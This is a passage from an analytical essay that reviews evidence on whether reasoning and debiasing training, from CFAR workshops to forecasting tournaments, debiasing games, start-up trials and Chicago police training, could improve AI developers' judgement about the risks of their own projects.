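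The remaining test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of those who saw the puzzle got it right, and afterwards 43% did. Assuming the two halves were about equal in size, the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26, so the result is consistent with either a useful improvement or none.

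Happiness rose by the same d of 0.19, but that change was significant because Keys could compare each person's happiness before and after the workshop, which removes the large differences between people. For the puzzle, Keys had to compare two different groups.

The study had no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the gains. People aged 27 change jobs, finish degrees and find partners whether or not they take a course. The share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58% to 67% over the year, and Keys thought this explained most of the rise in satisfaction with romance. He had some evidence that participants were not simply improving with time. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, but he found a rise of 0.24. People who answered the second survey late, up to 18 months after the first, had improved no more than those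 who answered after six months.

This evidence does not rule out regression to the mean, the tendency of people at an unusually low or high point to drift back towards their normal state. Someone who feels stuck may sign up for a workshop and feel less stuck a year later even if the workshop had no effect. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a low point (−10) or a high one (+10). Their answers averaged 0.4, and all five stressed that they were guessing. He also noted that many people booked months ahead, which gave them time to return to normal before the first survey.

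People who gained little may also have been less willing to fill in the second survey. If those who didn't answer had not changed at all, the gain in approaches to projects would shrink from 0.45 to 0.31 and the gain in work satisfaction from 0.36 to 0.25. Keys thought this assumption too pessimistic. For the last two workshops, he followed up with people until 88% had replied, and their average gain matched that of the full sample.

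CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012 that found gains in emotional stability and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to deal with problems). Keys cautioned that with few participants and many outcomes, some gains could be false positives, and the real effects were probably smaller than they looked. The 2015 study again found gains in both traits, of 0.13 and 0.16. Keys did not repeat the randomised design because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

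Keys wrote that CFAR's study did not focus on the accuracy of participants' beliefs or their impact on the world. This is the larger gap in the evidence for training AI developers. His results make it plausible that CFAR's workshops help people feel better about their work and organise it better, but a developer who gained only those benefits might finish a dangerous project sooner.

### Case studies and grants

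CFAR later tried to show its influence on the world more directly. In January 2017 it published case studies of its effect on three organisations: MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. In December it published a general impact report, on the same day that it released information about a fundraising campaign that brought in $759,829.

The institute is the most striking case. Salamon says that some participants in CFAR's programmes went on to co-found it. A defender of CFAR argued in 2016 that the institute's first big conference, which several former participants had helped to organise, had persuaded Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. If so, the workshops may have had a large effect through a few people, which an average over 135 survey responses would hide. But people inclined to start such an institute may also be inclined to attend a CFAR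 workshop, and the founders might have started it anyway. None of the three organisations was a company that had reconsidered an AI product.

A similar problem affects the stories CFAR heard from its former participants. In the comments under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, a reader recalled Salamon describing follow-up conversations in which people said they had done several impressive things since the workshop, but did not know whether it had anything to do with them. Hearing these stories one after another made the workshop seem obviously responsible. To find out whether it was, CFAR would also have had to call people who had wanted to attend but could not, and ask what they had done that year.

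Open Philanthropy paid for much of this work but was not fully convinced by it. It gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in July 2016 and $1 million over two years in January 2018, plus about $1.2 million for summer programmes. Open Philanthropy also wrote, in the assessment that praised the summer fellowship, that it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and had seen only limited improvement over two years. In February 2020 it made a final "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year.

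The foundation's one clear example of progress was recruitment. Other donors seem to have valued recruitment too. Salamon writes that from 2012 to 2020 a large majority of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help reduce the risk in some other way. CFAR could therefore satisfy its donors without finding out whether its students' judgement had improved.

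### What a workshop of 45 could reveal

Suppose CFAR had gathered all 45 students in the proposal Kumar describes and compared them a year later with 45 similar students who stayed at home. The outcome would be whether each student had changed an AI project because of its risks, for instance by adding a safety test, delaying a release or dropping the project. The organisers would have to define this outcome in advance, or they could count almost any change as a success.

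Some students would change their projects without any training. Call their share p₁, and call the share among trained students p₂. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers hope to find. Halving that difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of people they need. The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Using 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size.

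If 10% of untrained students would change a project and training doubled that to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 people in each group. With other group sizes, the share among trained students would have to reach these levels:

| People in each group | Share that training must produce, from a base of 10% |
|---|---|
| 23 | 44% |
| 45 | 33% |
| 196 | 20% |
| 270 | 18% |

With 45 students in each group, about 15 of the trained students would have to change their projects, compared with four or five of the others, for the trial to reliably detect an effect. If training doubled the rate, a trial of this size would miss the effect almost three times in four. The first row applies if about 23 people came to CFAR for ML, or if CFAR had split its 45 students in half and made one half wait for the training.

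The AIRCS workshops came closer to the necessary size. At nine a year for two years, with 15 people each, they had room for about 270. If more suitable people applied than MIRI could take, it could have drawn lots among the borderline applicants and followed up everyone who entered the draw. The number of people a study could use would be lower than 270, because some people came several times and many had no project to change. People at the same workshop also influence each other. If that gave their outcomes a correlation of even 0.05, each group of 15 would provide only as much information as about nine independent people.

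A trial that asks people whether they changed projects needs many participants, because each person gives only a yes or a no. A test that gives each person a score needs fewer, about 15.68/d² in each group, where d is the improvement in standard deviations. With 45 people in each group, a trial could detect an improvement of about 0.59 standard deviations in, say, forecasting accuracy. Detecting an improvement of 0.45 would take 78 in each group. CFAR for ML could therefore have shown whether it made students much better forecasters, if it had followed enough of them, but that would only have covered the first of the five steps from learning a skill to acting on a new conclusion. Right-or-wrong puzzles need large groups too, just as questions about changed projects do. Keys would have needed about 455 people in each group to confirm the rise from 34% to 43% on the puzzle about Jack and Anne.

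### Can an organisation with a settled view teach open inquiry?

When Salamon announced in December 2016 that CFAR would focus on AI safety, some of its supporters thought this would make its teaching worse. A lawyer who had attended one of the first courses, in 2011, gave the most detailed argument. He said that if the staff agreed that AI risk was the most important problem, and worked and socialized with people who also agreed, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the ways of reasoning that led to that conclusion. He thought they would also lose the ideas of people who think differently.

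He added that both an organisation working on climate change and its critics can check the temperature, but only experts could tell whether CFAR was reducing the risk from AI. He asked how many of those experts would still be able to tell CFAR it was failing if it had trained them to see it as a source of wisdom. He did not object to special courses for AI researchers and would have kept them at about half of CFAR's work.

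Another objection was that the new focus might put some participants off. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May commented on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least appeared to be. They doubted much of MIRI's work but were open to persuasion. A programme that wants developers to reconsider AI risk needs people like this, and an openly committed organisation may drive them away. One defender of the change argued that people can plan together more easily when each knows that the others are dedicated to AI safety. Such commitment is useful in a team of safety researchers, but requiring it is a poor way to reach developers who are not yet worried.

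Others asked whether AI experts needed the training. One reader thought that anyone who had mastered such a difficult field must already reason well. A defender of CFAR replied that intelligent people can be thoughtless outside their specialism, and that AI researchers have a motive to dismiss the danger, because otherwise they would have to admit that their own work might be harmful. The first reader answered that safety researchers also have a motive to believe in the danger, because without it they would be working on a problem that does not exist. Both are right about the motives, and a course that taught people to look for only one of them would be biased.

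The lawyer and the sceptic were responding to a second post, in which Salamon answered her first critics nine days after the announcement. She promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if the staff thought it misleading or likely to lead to the wrong conclusion. It would also introduce them to good thinkers on any side and avoid any method that would work less well if students knew the reasoning behind it. She would not promise to treat every cause equally, because CFAR was too small to pursue them all. She also admitted handling the matter badly with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 expecting to build an organisation that favoured no particular cause. The lawyer appreciated her openness but did not think it would be enough.

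Some readers proposed two organisations, one for AI safety and one for reasoning in general. Salamon guessed there was not enough money or staff to run both well. She mentioned a small spin-off under Julia Galef, then CFAR's president, that would hold double crux conversations with people in technology and universities and take no position on AI. Another reader suggested an experiment in which a general CFAR and an AI-safety CFAR would work separately for two years, then each write a curriculum for the other. If the general group wrote the better course for AI researchers, the focus on AI safety would have been a handicap.

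Her promise to use only methods that work in the open is a demanding standard that outsiders can check. AIRCS met it only in part. MIRI told the applicant in advance that it wanted to meet him before deciding, but he learned only afterwards that the recruiter had already doubted he was suitable. If he had known, he might have decided he had little to lose and given his full answer about the simulation.

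Nine years later, Salamon agreed with part of the criticism. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she writes that she had been frightened about AI risk all the time and had gone to the workshops partly to make progress on it. She was mostly interested in participants who might do good safety work, give money or spread the group's ideas, and was too tired to pay much attention to people with other skills who might have broadened the staff's thinking. When people criticised CFAR in public, she sometimes felt she had to withhold information about how it worked so that they could not criticise it again.

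This is close to what the lawyer had predicted, although it is one leader's recollection. Salamon's complaint is that she and many of her colleagues tried to change their students without being equally willing to let the students change them. She did not conclude that holding a view makes honest teaching impossible. An organisation could hold a firm view on AI risk and avoid this fault if it were as pleased with a student who left less worried, for good reasons, as with one who left for a job at MIRI. But CFAR's donors and its partner had much more reason to be pleased with the student who took the job.

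### The revival

CFAR held few workshops after the pandemic began. It ran four in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, then no mainline workshop for three years. In November 2025 it began piloting a new version, and it scheduled a second workshop for January 2026 in or near Austin, Texas. In June 2026 *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, announced one more, from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area.

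About two-thirds of the material is the same as before, including trigger-action plans and the "inner simulator", which means imagining an outcome and noticing whether it would be surprising. The new third encourages participants to rely on their own judgement when they try a technique. The instructors now work part-time, so they can more easily admit that something has failed or close the organisation down. Salamon reports that some old friends and colleagues doubted CFAR should start again. Sabien, who wrote its handbook, publicly opposed it.

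Salamon says the new CFAR does not work backwards from a goal for AI, recruit people into AI safety or try to persuade anyone to support better AI policy. She no longer asks donors to give for those reasons, which removes much of the conflict behind the 2016 dispute but also the income those appeals brought in. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and at the end of 2025 CFAR had enough money for about four months. Most of its techniques remain untested in randomised trials, and Salamon does not prioritise having as much data behind them as possible.

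Neither organisation has replaced the programmes for AI researchers. MIRI's page still lists no AIRCS workshop after early 2020, and CFAR presents its new workshops as general courses for a varied group of about 25 people. An engineer at an AI company could sign up for one, but she would attend as a member of the public and have to apply the material to her own project herself. Salamon hopes that people who learn to check whether their work is producing results they can see and approve of will be less inclined to help AI companies, though she adds that "this is only a hope".

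## Does training improve judgement, and does the improvement last?

CFAR never established whether its workshops made people's beliefs more accurate. Forecasting tournaments provided a better test. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournaments, and five university teams competed to predict world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, trained a randomly chosen group of its volunteers and left the rest untrained.

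### An hour of forecasting lessons

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of four forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from comparison classes, as in the outside view, and to adjust a forecast according to how informative new evidence is. It also taught them to average independent estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and watch for common biases. From the third year, it included advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

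The volunteers then chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer each year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. In the final two years their average age was 41 and two-thirds had done some graduate study, so they were probably more like AI developers than the undergraduates in many psychology experiments are.

The trained group did better every year. Chang and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Halving their figures puts them on the 0-to-1 scale of the earlier examples, and their standardised scores give the approximate effect sizes:

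| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Reported improvement | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% | 0.3 |

In the first year, a separate group learned to imagine best and worst cases and to question their assumptions. They improved by 11%, about as much as the people who learned the techniques above.

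Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions, says she is 90% sure each time, and is right 75 times. Her Brier score is 0.21. If she gave the same answers but said she was 80% sure, her score would improve to 0.19. An hour of training in the first year improved forecasters' scores by about that much. Trained forecasters became less overconfident, and they also got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

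A change of that size would matter only in a close decision. In the invented release decision, delay was worthwhile if the risk was above 10%. If an engineer's confidence that the agent was safe fell from 90% to 80%, their estimate of the risk would rise from 10% to 20%, which would justify delay. But the team in the example started out 99% sure. The same proportional change in the odds would raise its estimate of the risk from 1% to about 2%, and it would still release the agent.

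One weakness of the comparison is that Chang and colleagues left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. In the first year, this left 152 untrained people but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the groups began at about the same size, more of the trained people had lost interest, and those who stayed may have been unusually keen. This probably explains little of the gain, because training also helped in a much larger sample from which only 7% dropped out in the first year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) analysed that sample in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, which covers the first two years and includes people who forecast in teams.

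### What practice and teamwork added

Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. In the second year, untrained people who had already spent a year forecasting scored no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they scored slightly worse than newcomers. People who returned to a question and revised their forecast were more accurate, and trained people did this more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year compared with 1.9 in the untrained group. More frequent revision accounted for part of the trained group's advantage in the first and third years. But people chose how often to revise, and someone who revises a forecast shortly before the deadline has also seen more news. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they allowed for when and how often people made forecasts.

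The trained group was ahead at both the beginning and the end of each tournament, which lasted about nine months. This suggests that a short course can have a lasting effect if people keep using what they learned and can look back at the material. It doesn't show that people remember an hour's lesson for nine months, because the volunteers could reread the material whenever they liked.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which techniques they had used. Chang and colleagues found that using comparison classes had the clearest link with accuracy, but forecasters ticked that box for only 580 of their 6,714 explanations, or about 9%. The technique may not explain the whole link, since questions with an obvious historical record may be easier. The advice on politics had no clear link with accuracy.

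Teamwork improved forecasts more than training did. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts that people made in the middle two weeks of the period each question was open. In the second year, training on its own lowered the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, by 8% compared with untrained people working alone. Teamwork on its own lowered it by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The project also put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of 12. Their score was 51% lower, though they had been chosen because they were already good at forecasting.

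Working together doesn't account for all of the 18%, because team members also learned how to criticise each other's forecasts and keep up high standards of evidence. But the training added less for people in teams, which is how most AI developers work. In the first and last weeks of a question that year, trained teams did no better than untrained ones. A company that wanted better forecasts of its safety tests might gain more by having several people forecast them together than by sending each person on a course.

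### One session against six biases

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could reduce particular biases. In each of two experiments in Pittsburgh, they randomly assigned about 240 people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour.

The first experiment covered three biases:

- confirmation bias, which means seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes
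- the bias blind spot, which means thinking oneself less biased than other people
- the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining someone's behaviour by their character when their circumstances were responsible.

The second experiment covered three biases: anchoring, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, and assuming that other people share one's own feelings and values.

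In the first game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tempt her into each bias. After every level, experts explain the biases, she finds out how biased her own choices were, and she practises on new problems. The video has explanations, acted examples and advice, but no feedback. Participants took a test of bias before the session, another straight afterwards, and a third online two or three months later:

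| Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

Confirmation bias is probably the most important of the six biases for someone judging her own project. The game reduced it by 1.09 standard deviations at first and by 0.58 after eight weeks, so about half the effect remained. The video reduced it by 0.38 at first and by 0.26 after eight weeks.

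Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test more than once. Repeated testing can't explain why the game did better than the video overall, because both groups took the same tests. In each experiment, 19% of the people who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up, and they may have learned the least.

The video taught people to recognise biases better than the game did, but the people who played the game went on to show less bias. In the first experiment, scores on a recognition test rose from about 35 out of 100 to 69 after the video and 59 after the game. Course designers who judge a method by how well students can name and define biases could therefore choose the weaker one. This suggests that exercises with personal feedback would help AI developers more than a lecture on cognitive bias, even if the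 lecture taught them more about the subject.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether the training helped with forms of bias it had not covered. The game taught people about three forms of confirmation bias, and the test covered six. Straight afterwards, players had improved about equally on the practised and unpractised forms. Eight weeks later, they had kept more of the gain on the unpractised forms (d = 0.65) than on the practised ones (d = 0.24). This is encouraging, if odd, but every test consisted of short problems from researchers who had taught the participants about bias, so the participants had good reason to be on their guard.

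### A launch decision in disguise

Kahneman, among others, doubted that people would correct their biases at work, where nothing reminds them to. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this by hiding the link between the training and the test. They offered the first of the two games to graduate business students at HEC Paris as a free way to improve their managerial decisions. Almost everyone accepted and chose whichever session suited them. In one of their ordinary classes, a different teacher gave them an unannounced business case to solve. Some had played the game by then and others had not.

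In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a certain and substantial cost. Racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and seems inconclusive on its own. A second graph, with a different vertical scale, shows the races in which nothing went wrong. The student must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

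Of the 108 untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 trained students. The printed version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's online abstract now gives 19%. The lower figure fits the raw shares, because the gap of 13 percentage points is about 19% of 72%. With this many students, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 2 to 24 points.

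This resembles an engineer's decision about whether to approve a launch. Going ahead is financially attractive, and the student has the data that would warn her against it but may not put them together. An AI developer could be in the same position if one report listed the tests her system had failed and another listed those it had passed. The students had trained on quite different kinds of problem, in a story about corporate fraud, and nobody reminded them of the training.

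Most of the trained students still chose to race, and their decision differed from a real AI launch in several ways. They decided alone, with no manager pressing them and no colleagues to contradict. They had read about the racing team only that day, whereas a developer may have spent two years on her system. The data in the case also pointed to a clear answer, and the data on a new AI system may not.

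The students were also not randomly assigned, so those who signed up for early sessions may have been better decision makers to begin with. They scored higher on a short test of the tendency to question an intuitive answer, although the training may have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained after they adjusted for these scores and for grades. They then compared only the 94 students who had played the game within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. The gap in this group was larger, with 73% of the untrained and 48% of the trained students choosing to race.

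The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had trained about six or seven weeks before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups, but the second had only 57 people. Its rate was 9 points lower than the untrained students' rate, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect in a group of that size.

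*Rewiring decision making*, PsyPost's account of the study for general readers, cautions that the result rests on a single field experiment.

### Better judgement or just more doubt

The correct answer in the racing case is to withdraw, so a course that only made people more cautious would appear to improve their judgement. To address this, Sellier and colleagues controlled for students' confidence in their decisions. Trained students were less confident, but the effect of training on the racing decision remained.

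The students' written reasons don't settle whether training improved their judgement. According to Sellier and colleagues, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07 for untrained students. They did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the fact that should have decided the matter. They may have been less inclined to pile up reasons for a choice they already favoured, or they may have become warier without seeing the danger more clearly. A second case, in which the data showed that racing was safe, would help to separate these explanations, because students with better judgement would choose to race.

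Studies of a game that teaches people to spot misinformation show why training should be tested on true claims as well as false ones. An early experiment found that people who played the game were less likely to believe false tweets. In *Mixed news about the Bad News Game*, four teams of psychology students repeated the experiment with more true tweets. All four also found that players believed false tweets less, but belief in true tweets fell by as much, or nearly as much. The players had become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false.

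Suppose a developer reads 100 reassuring claims about her system, of which 50 are true. Before a course, she believes 40 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, so she judges 70 correctly. Afterwards, she believes 30 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. She now rejects ten more false claims but also ten more true ones, so she still judges 70 correctly. This might still be worthwhile if believing a false reassurance does far more harm than doubting a true one. But the course would have made her more cautious without making her more accurate, and anyone who wanted more caution could get it more directly by lowering the level of risk at which she must stop.

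The forecasting tournaments largely avoid this problem, because the Brier score penalises people for exaggerating a risk as well as for dismissing it. These tournaments are the best evidence that training makes people more accurate.

### How far a skill travels

Experts often fail to carry good judgement from one subject to another, and Morewedge and colleagues give several examples. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident on general knowledge questions. Doctors, like patients, choose different treatments depending on whether they see the same results as survival rates or death rates. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training. An AI researcher who reasons carefully about a training run might likewise be careless about what the finished system could do to the public.

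Longer teaching has a better record. Courses in statistics, and graduate training in psychology or medicine, seem to make people use statistical reasoning more in everyday life. But Chang and colleagues point out that studies of such courses did not assign students at random, so those who took them may already have differed from those who didn't. They also conclude from earlier research that just telling people about biases is the cheapest and least effective method.

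Few researchers have tested whether people keep a debiasing skill for more than two weeks, and hardly any have tested whether people can use it on a different kind of task. Sellier and colleagues suggest three reasons their game might have succeeded where other training failed: it held players' attention, it gave them a lot of practice and feedback, and it had them apply the same advice to several kinds of problem. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. If the third is right, a course for developers should include problems from outside AI, though developers might find them less relevant.

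*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to judging disasters. The participants were 118 master's students and 71 of the analysts who estimate one European country's risks from floods, war, pandemics and other threats. The 71 were more than half of the country's analysts in this role, though only 56 gave usable answers. Both groups had about 40 minutes of training, which consisted of a talk on biases and a group exercise based on the racing case. They answered questions before and afterwards, some about national risks and some about other subjects.

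The analysts began with less confirmation bias than the students, even on subjects outside their work, which the researchers had not expected. Both groups showed less bias after the training, and the analysts improved about as much as the students. This is encouraging for training AI developers because it suggests that experts can still improve. But the analysts still gave the biased answer at least 35% of the time. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The analysts also completed it in a single conference session, so it can't show whether their improvement lasted. The questions tested how people look for evidence, not whether their estimates of the chance of a flood or a nuclear accident had become more accurate.

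### Harms that give no feedback

The forecasting questions in the tournaments stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. A developer worried about a catastrophe may have to judge an event that would be decades away and has never happened.

Some evidence suggests the lessons would still help. Trained forecasters were ahead early in each tournament, before most of the questions had closed, so they didn't need months of feedback to benefit. Chang and colleagues note that comparison classes were useful even for events that sceptics regard as unique, such as Greece leaving the euro. They apply the same method to whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When the war began, about 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, and about 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons of some kind. Counting only the Middle East gives about 17%. An analyst who began with any of these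 figures would have needed very strong evidence to become almost certain that Iraq had such weapons. Mellers and colleagues also found that training still improved forecasts when measured by the logarithmic score, which suits rare disasters better.

But Iraq was one of nearly 200 countries, and the comparison classes all gave low figures. In the invented release decision, which involved an AI system without precedent, estimates ranged from 5% to 50% depending on which class the team chose. The Good Judgment Project could also see which forecasters were doing well and revise its lessons accordingly, which nobody can do with forecasts of a disaster that hasn't happened. Morewedge and colleagues write that whether people can become expert at a judgement seems to depend on how clear the feedback is, how often the event occurs, and how many factors determine it. Weather forecasters find out the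 next day whether it rained. A developer estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no such feedback, because the event hasn't happened, and many factors would determine whether it does.

Experience would be slow to correct a developer's estimate of risk. Suppose one developer thinks each release has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and another thinks it has a 5% chance. After 20 releases without an accident, the evidence favours the first developer's estimate by only about 2.3 to 1, since 0.99²⁰ is 82% and 0.95²⁰ is 36%. A ratio of 20 to 1 would require about 73 releases in a row without an accident, all similar enough to count as repeats of the same test. Few AI companies will ever have such a record, because the systems they release keep changing.

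## Does training in reasoning change what professionals do at work?

A developer who has learned to question her estimates still has to do it at work months later, without a teacher prompting her. Few researchers have studied what trained people do differently once they return to their jobs. The best evidence on people who could drop a project if they changed their minds comes from founders of new companies.

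### Founders who learned to test their ideas

Camuffo and three colleagues taught 116 Italian start-ups in Milan in 2016 and published the results in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues added three more randomised trials, in Milan, Turin and London, and analysed all 759 firms together in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024). They advertised a free management course and didn't tell applicants what approach it would teach.

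Every founder took a course, so the trials compared two ways of teaching the same material. Both groups had the same number of sessions (ten in the first trial) and the same instructors. They learned to map a business on one page, interview customers, and run surveys and experiments. The comparison group used these tools however they liked. The science group also learned to write down a theory of why customers would want the product, draw predictions from it that could turn out to be false, test them, and revise their beliefs.

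A founder in London who sold consumer electronics theorized that customers knew little about technology and only wanted a particular problem solved. If that was true, a memory card should sell better when he advertised it as the solution for a specific device. He tried this with some cards, and they sold much better than the ones he advertised in the usual way.

Researchers phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. Over that time, 34% of the firms abandoned their projects. The science group was 9.8 percentage points more likely to do so (roughly 39%, compared with 29% of the others). Firms in the science group that gave up also did so about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

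| Trial | Firms | Increase in share abandoning the project | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 points | No |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 points | Yes |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 points | No |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 points | Yes |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 points | Yes |

With 759 firms, the true increase could plausibly be between about 3 and 17 percentage points. At the best estimate, one more founder dropped a project for about every ten who were taught the approach. The earlier calculation for a workshop of 45 AI students assumed an effect of about this size, and the results for founders make that assumption look reasonable.

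The larger sample also corrected a finding from the first trial. In 2016 the science group made more "radical pivots", meaning major changes to what a firm offers or whom it serves. Across all four trials, the training did not clearly change the total number of pivots. The science group was 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 percentage points less likely to pivot more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues think these founders had a better idea of which change was worth trying, so they didn't keep switching.

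### How much the founders used the lesson

The interviewers also measured whether founders used the approach at work. They asked open questions about recent decisions, listened for theories, predictions and tests, and scored each founder from 0 to 5 on a scale the founders did not know about. The science group scored 0.32 points higher on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a small change in habits compared with the rise in abandoned projects. The scale may have been too crude to pick up everything founders learned, or the course may have discouraged some of them without changing how they reasoned.

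Camuffo and colleagues model how the course could have this effect. A founder estimates the chance that her idea will succeed and commits to it if the chance is above some threshold. If it isn't, she considers her next idea. She switches to it if she expects it to clear the threshold, and gives up otherwise.

In this model, the course can make a founder less likely to give up by helping her find good ideas sooner. It can also make her more likely to give up, because she becomes more aware of what could go wrong and sets a higher threshold. Camuffo and colleagues call this second effect "methodic doubt" and conclude that it had the stronger influence on whether founders gave up. Suppose a founder gives her current idea a 35% chance and her next one 30%. She commits to the first if her threshold is 25% but abandons both if it is 40%, even though her estimates are the same. An AI developer could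 likewise become harder to satisfy without getting better at estimating risk.

Nobody can observe how the abandoned ventures would have done, so it is hard to tell whether the founders were right to stop. Revenue is limited evidence that they were. The science group earned about €7,000 more on average than the comparison group, a difference that Camuffo and colleagues found statistically significant. But many firms earned nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about €12,000 in either direction. The evidence for the rise in abandoned projects is much stronger than the evidence for the difference in revenue.

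Like AI developers, founders are attached to their own ideas, have put work into them, and often have to judge them with little record to go on. The London trial included established small firms as well as new ones, and the effect there was about average, so the training doesn't seem to work only on people who are just starting out.

However, a founder usually drops a venture because she thinks it will fail in the market, and stopping saves her time and money. Most founders also don't need anyone's permission to stop. An AI developer might test her assumptions just as carefully and learn that a risky product will sell well. The London founder used the method to sell more memory cards. These trials show that people can learn to question their own projects when they gain from an honest answer, but not that they will do so when the answer would cost them money and mainly protect others.

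### Police officers who learned to look for another explanation

Police officers make decisions that can harm other people. An officer might see a large man shouting in a dark alley with something glinting in his hand. It could be a gun, a phone or a bottle. An officer who settles on the first explanation that comes to mind may shoot someone who was holding a phone.

Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, tested a course meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Their sample was 2,070 Chicago officers, nearly a fifth of the department's active officers, and they randomly assigned 1,059 of them to the course. All officers had to complete 32 hours of training that year, so the comparison group took other police courses instead.

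The new course lasted 16 hours, split into four sessions. Officers learned to notice when stress was affecting them and to recognise "thinking traps", such as assuming the worst, taking a person's behaviour as a personal insult, or noticing only the facts that fit a first impression. They practised separating what a camera would have recorded from their interpretation of it. They also worked through about 12 simulator exercises, in which life-size people on a screen responded to the officers' words and actions. After each exercise, trainers asked the officers what they had seen, what else could have explained it, and which details they had missed. Sessions were usually several weeks apart, so officers could try the lessons on patrol and discuss them when they returned.

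Over the four months after training, the police department's own records showed:

| Outcome | Comparison officers | Change among trained officers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal uses of force, per 1,000 officers a month | 38 | Down 23% |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers a month | 37 | Down 23% |
| Days off through injury, per officer a month | 1.2 | Down by nearly half |
| Index of other police activity | – | No clear change |

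The discretionary arrests were for offences such as disobeying an officer or disorderly conduct, where an officer could often have settled the matter another way. Dube and colleagues had chosen this category in advance because they expected irritation to play a large part in such arrests. They had not planned to analyse injuries, so the injury result is more tentative.

Officers in the comparison group each used force about once every two years on average. The department had to train about 28 officers, for a total of roughly 450 hours, to prevent one recorded use of force over four months. At these rates, the trained officers would have recorded about 123 uses of force in that period, and the slightly smaller comparison group about 154. With counts this low, the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than 23%. Trained and untrained officers also worked alongside each other, so some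 of the lessons may have spread and made the training's effect look smaller than it was.

### Whether the officers had only become more cautious

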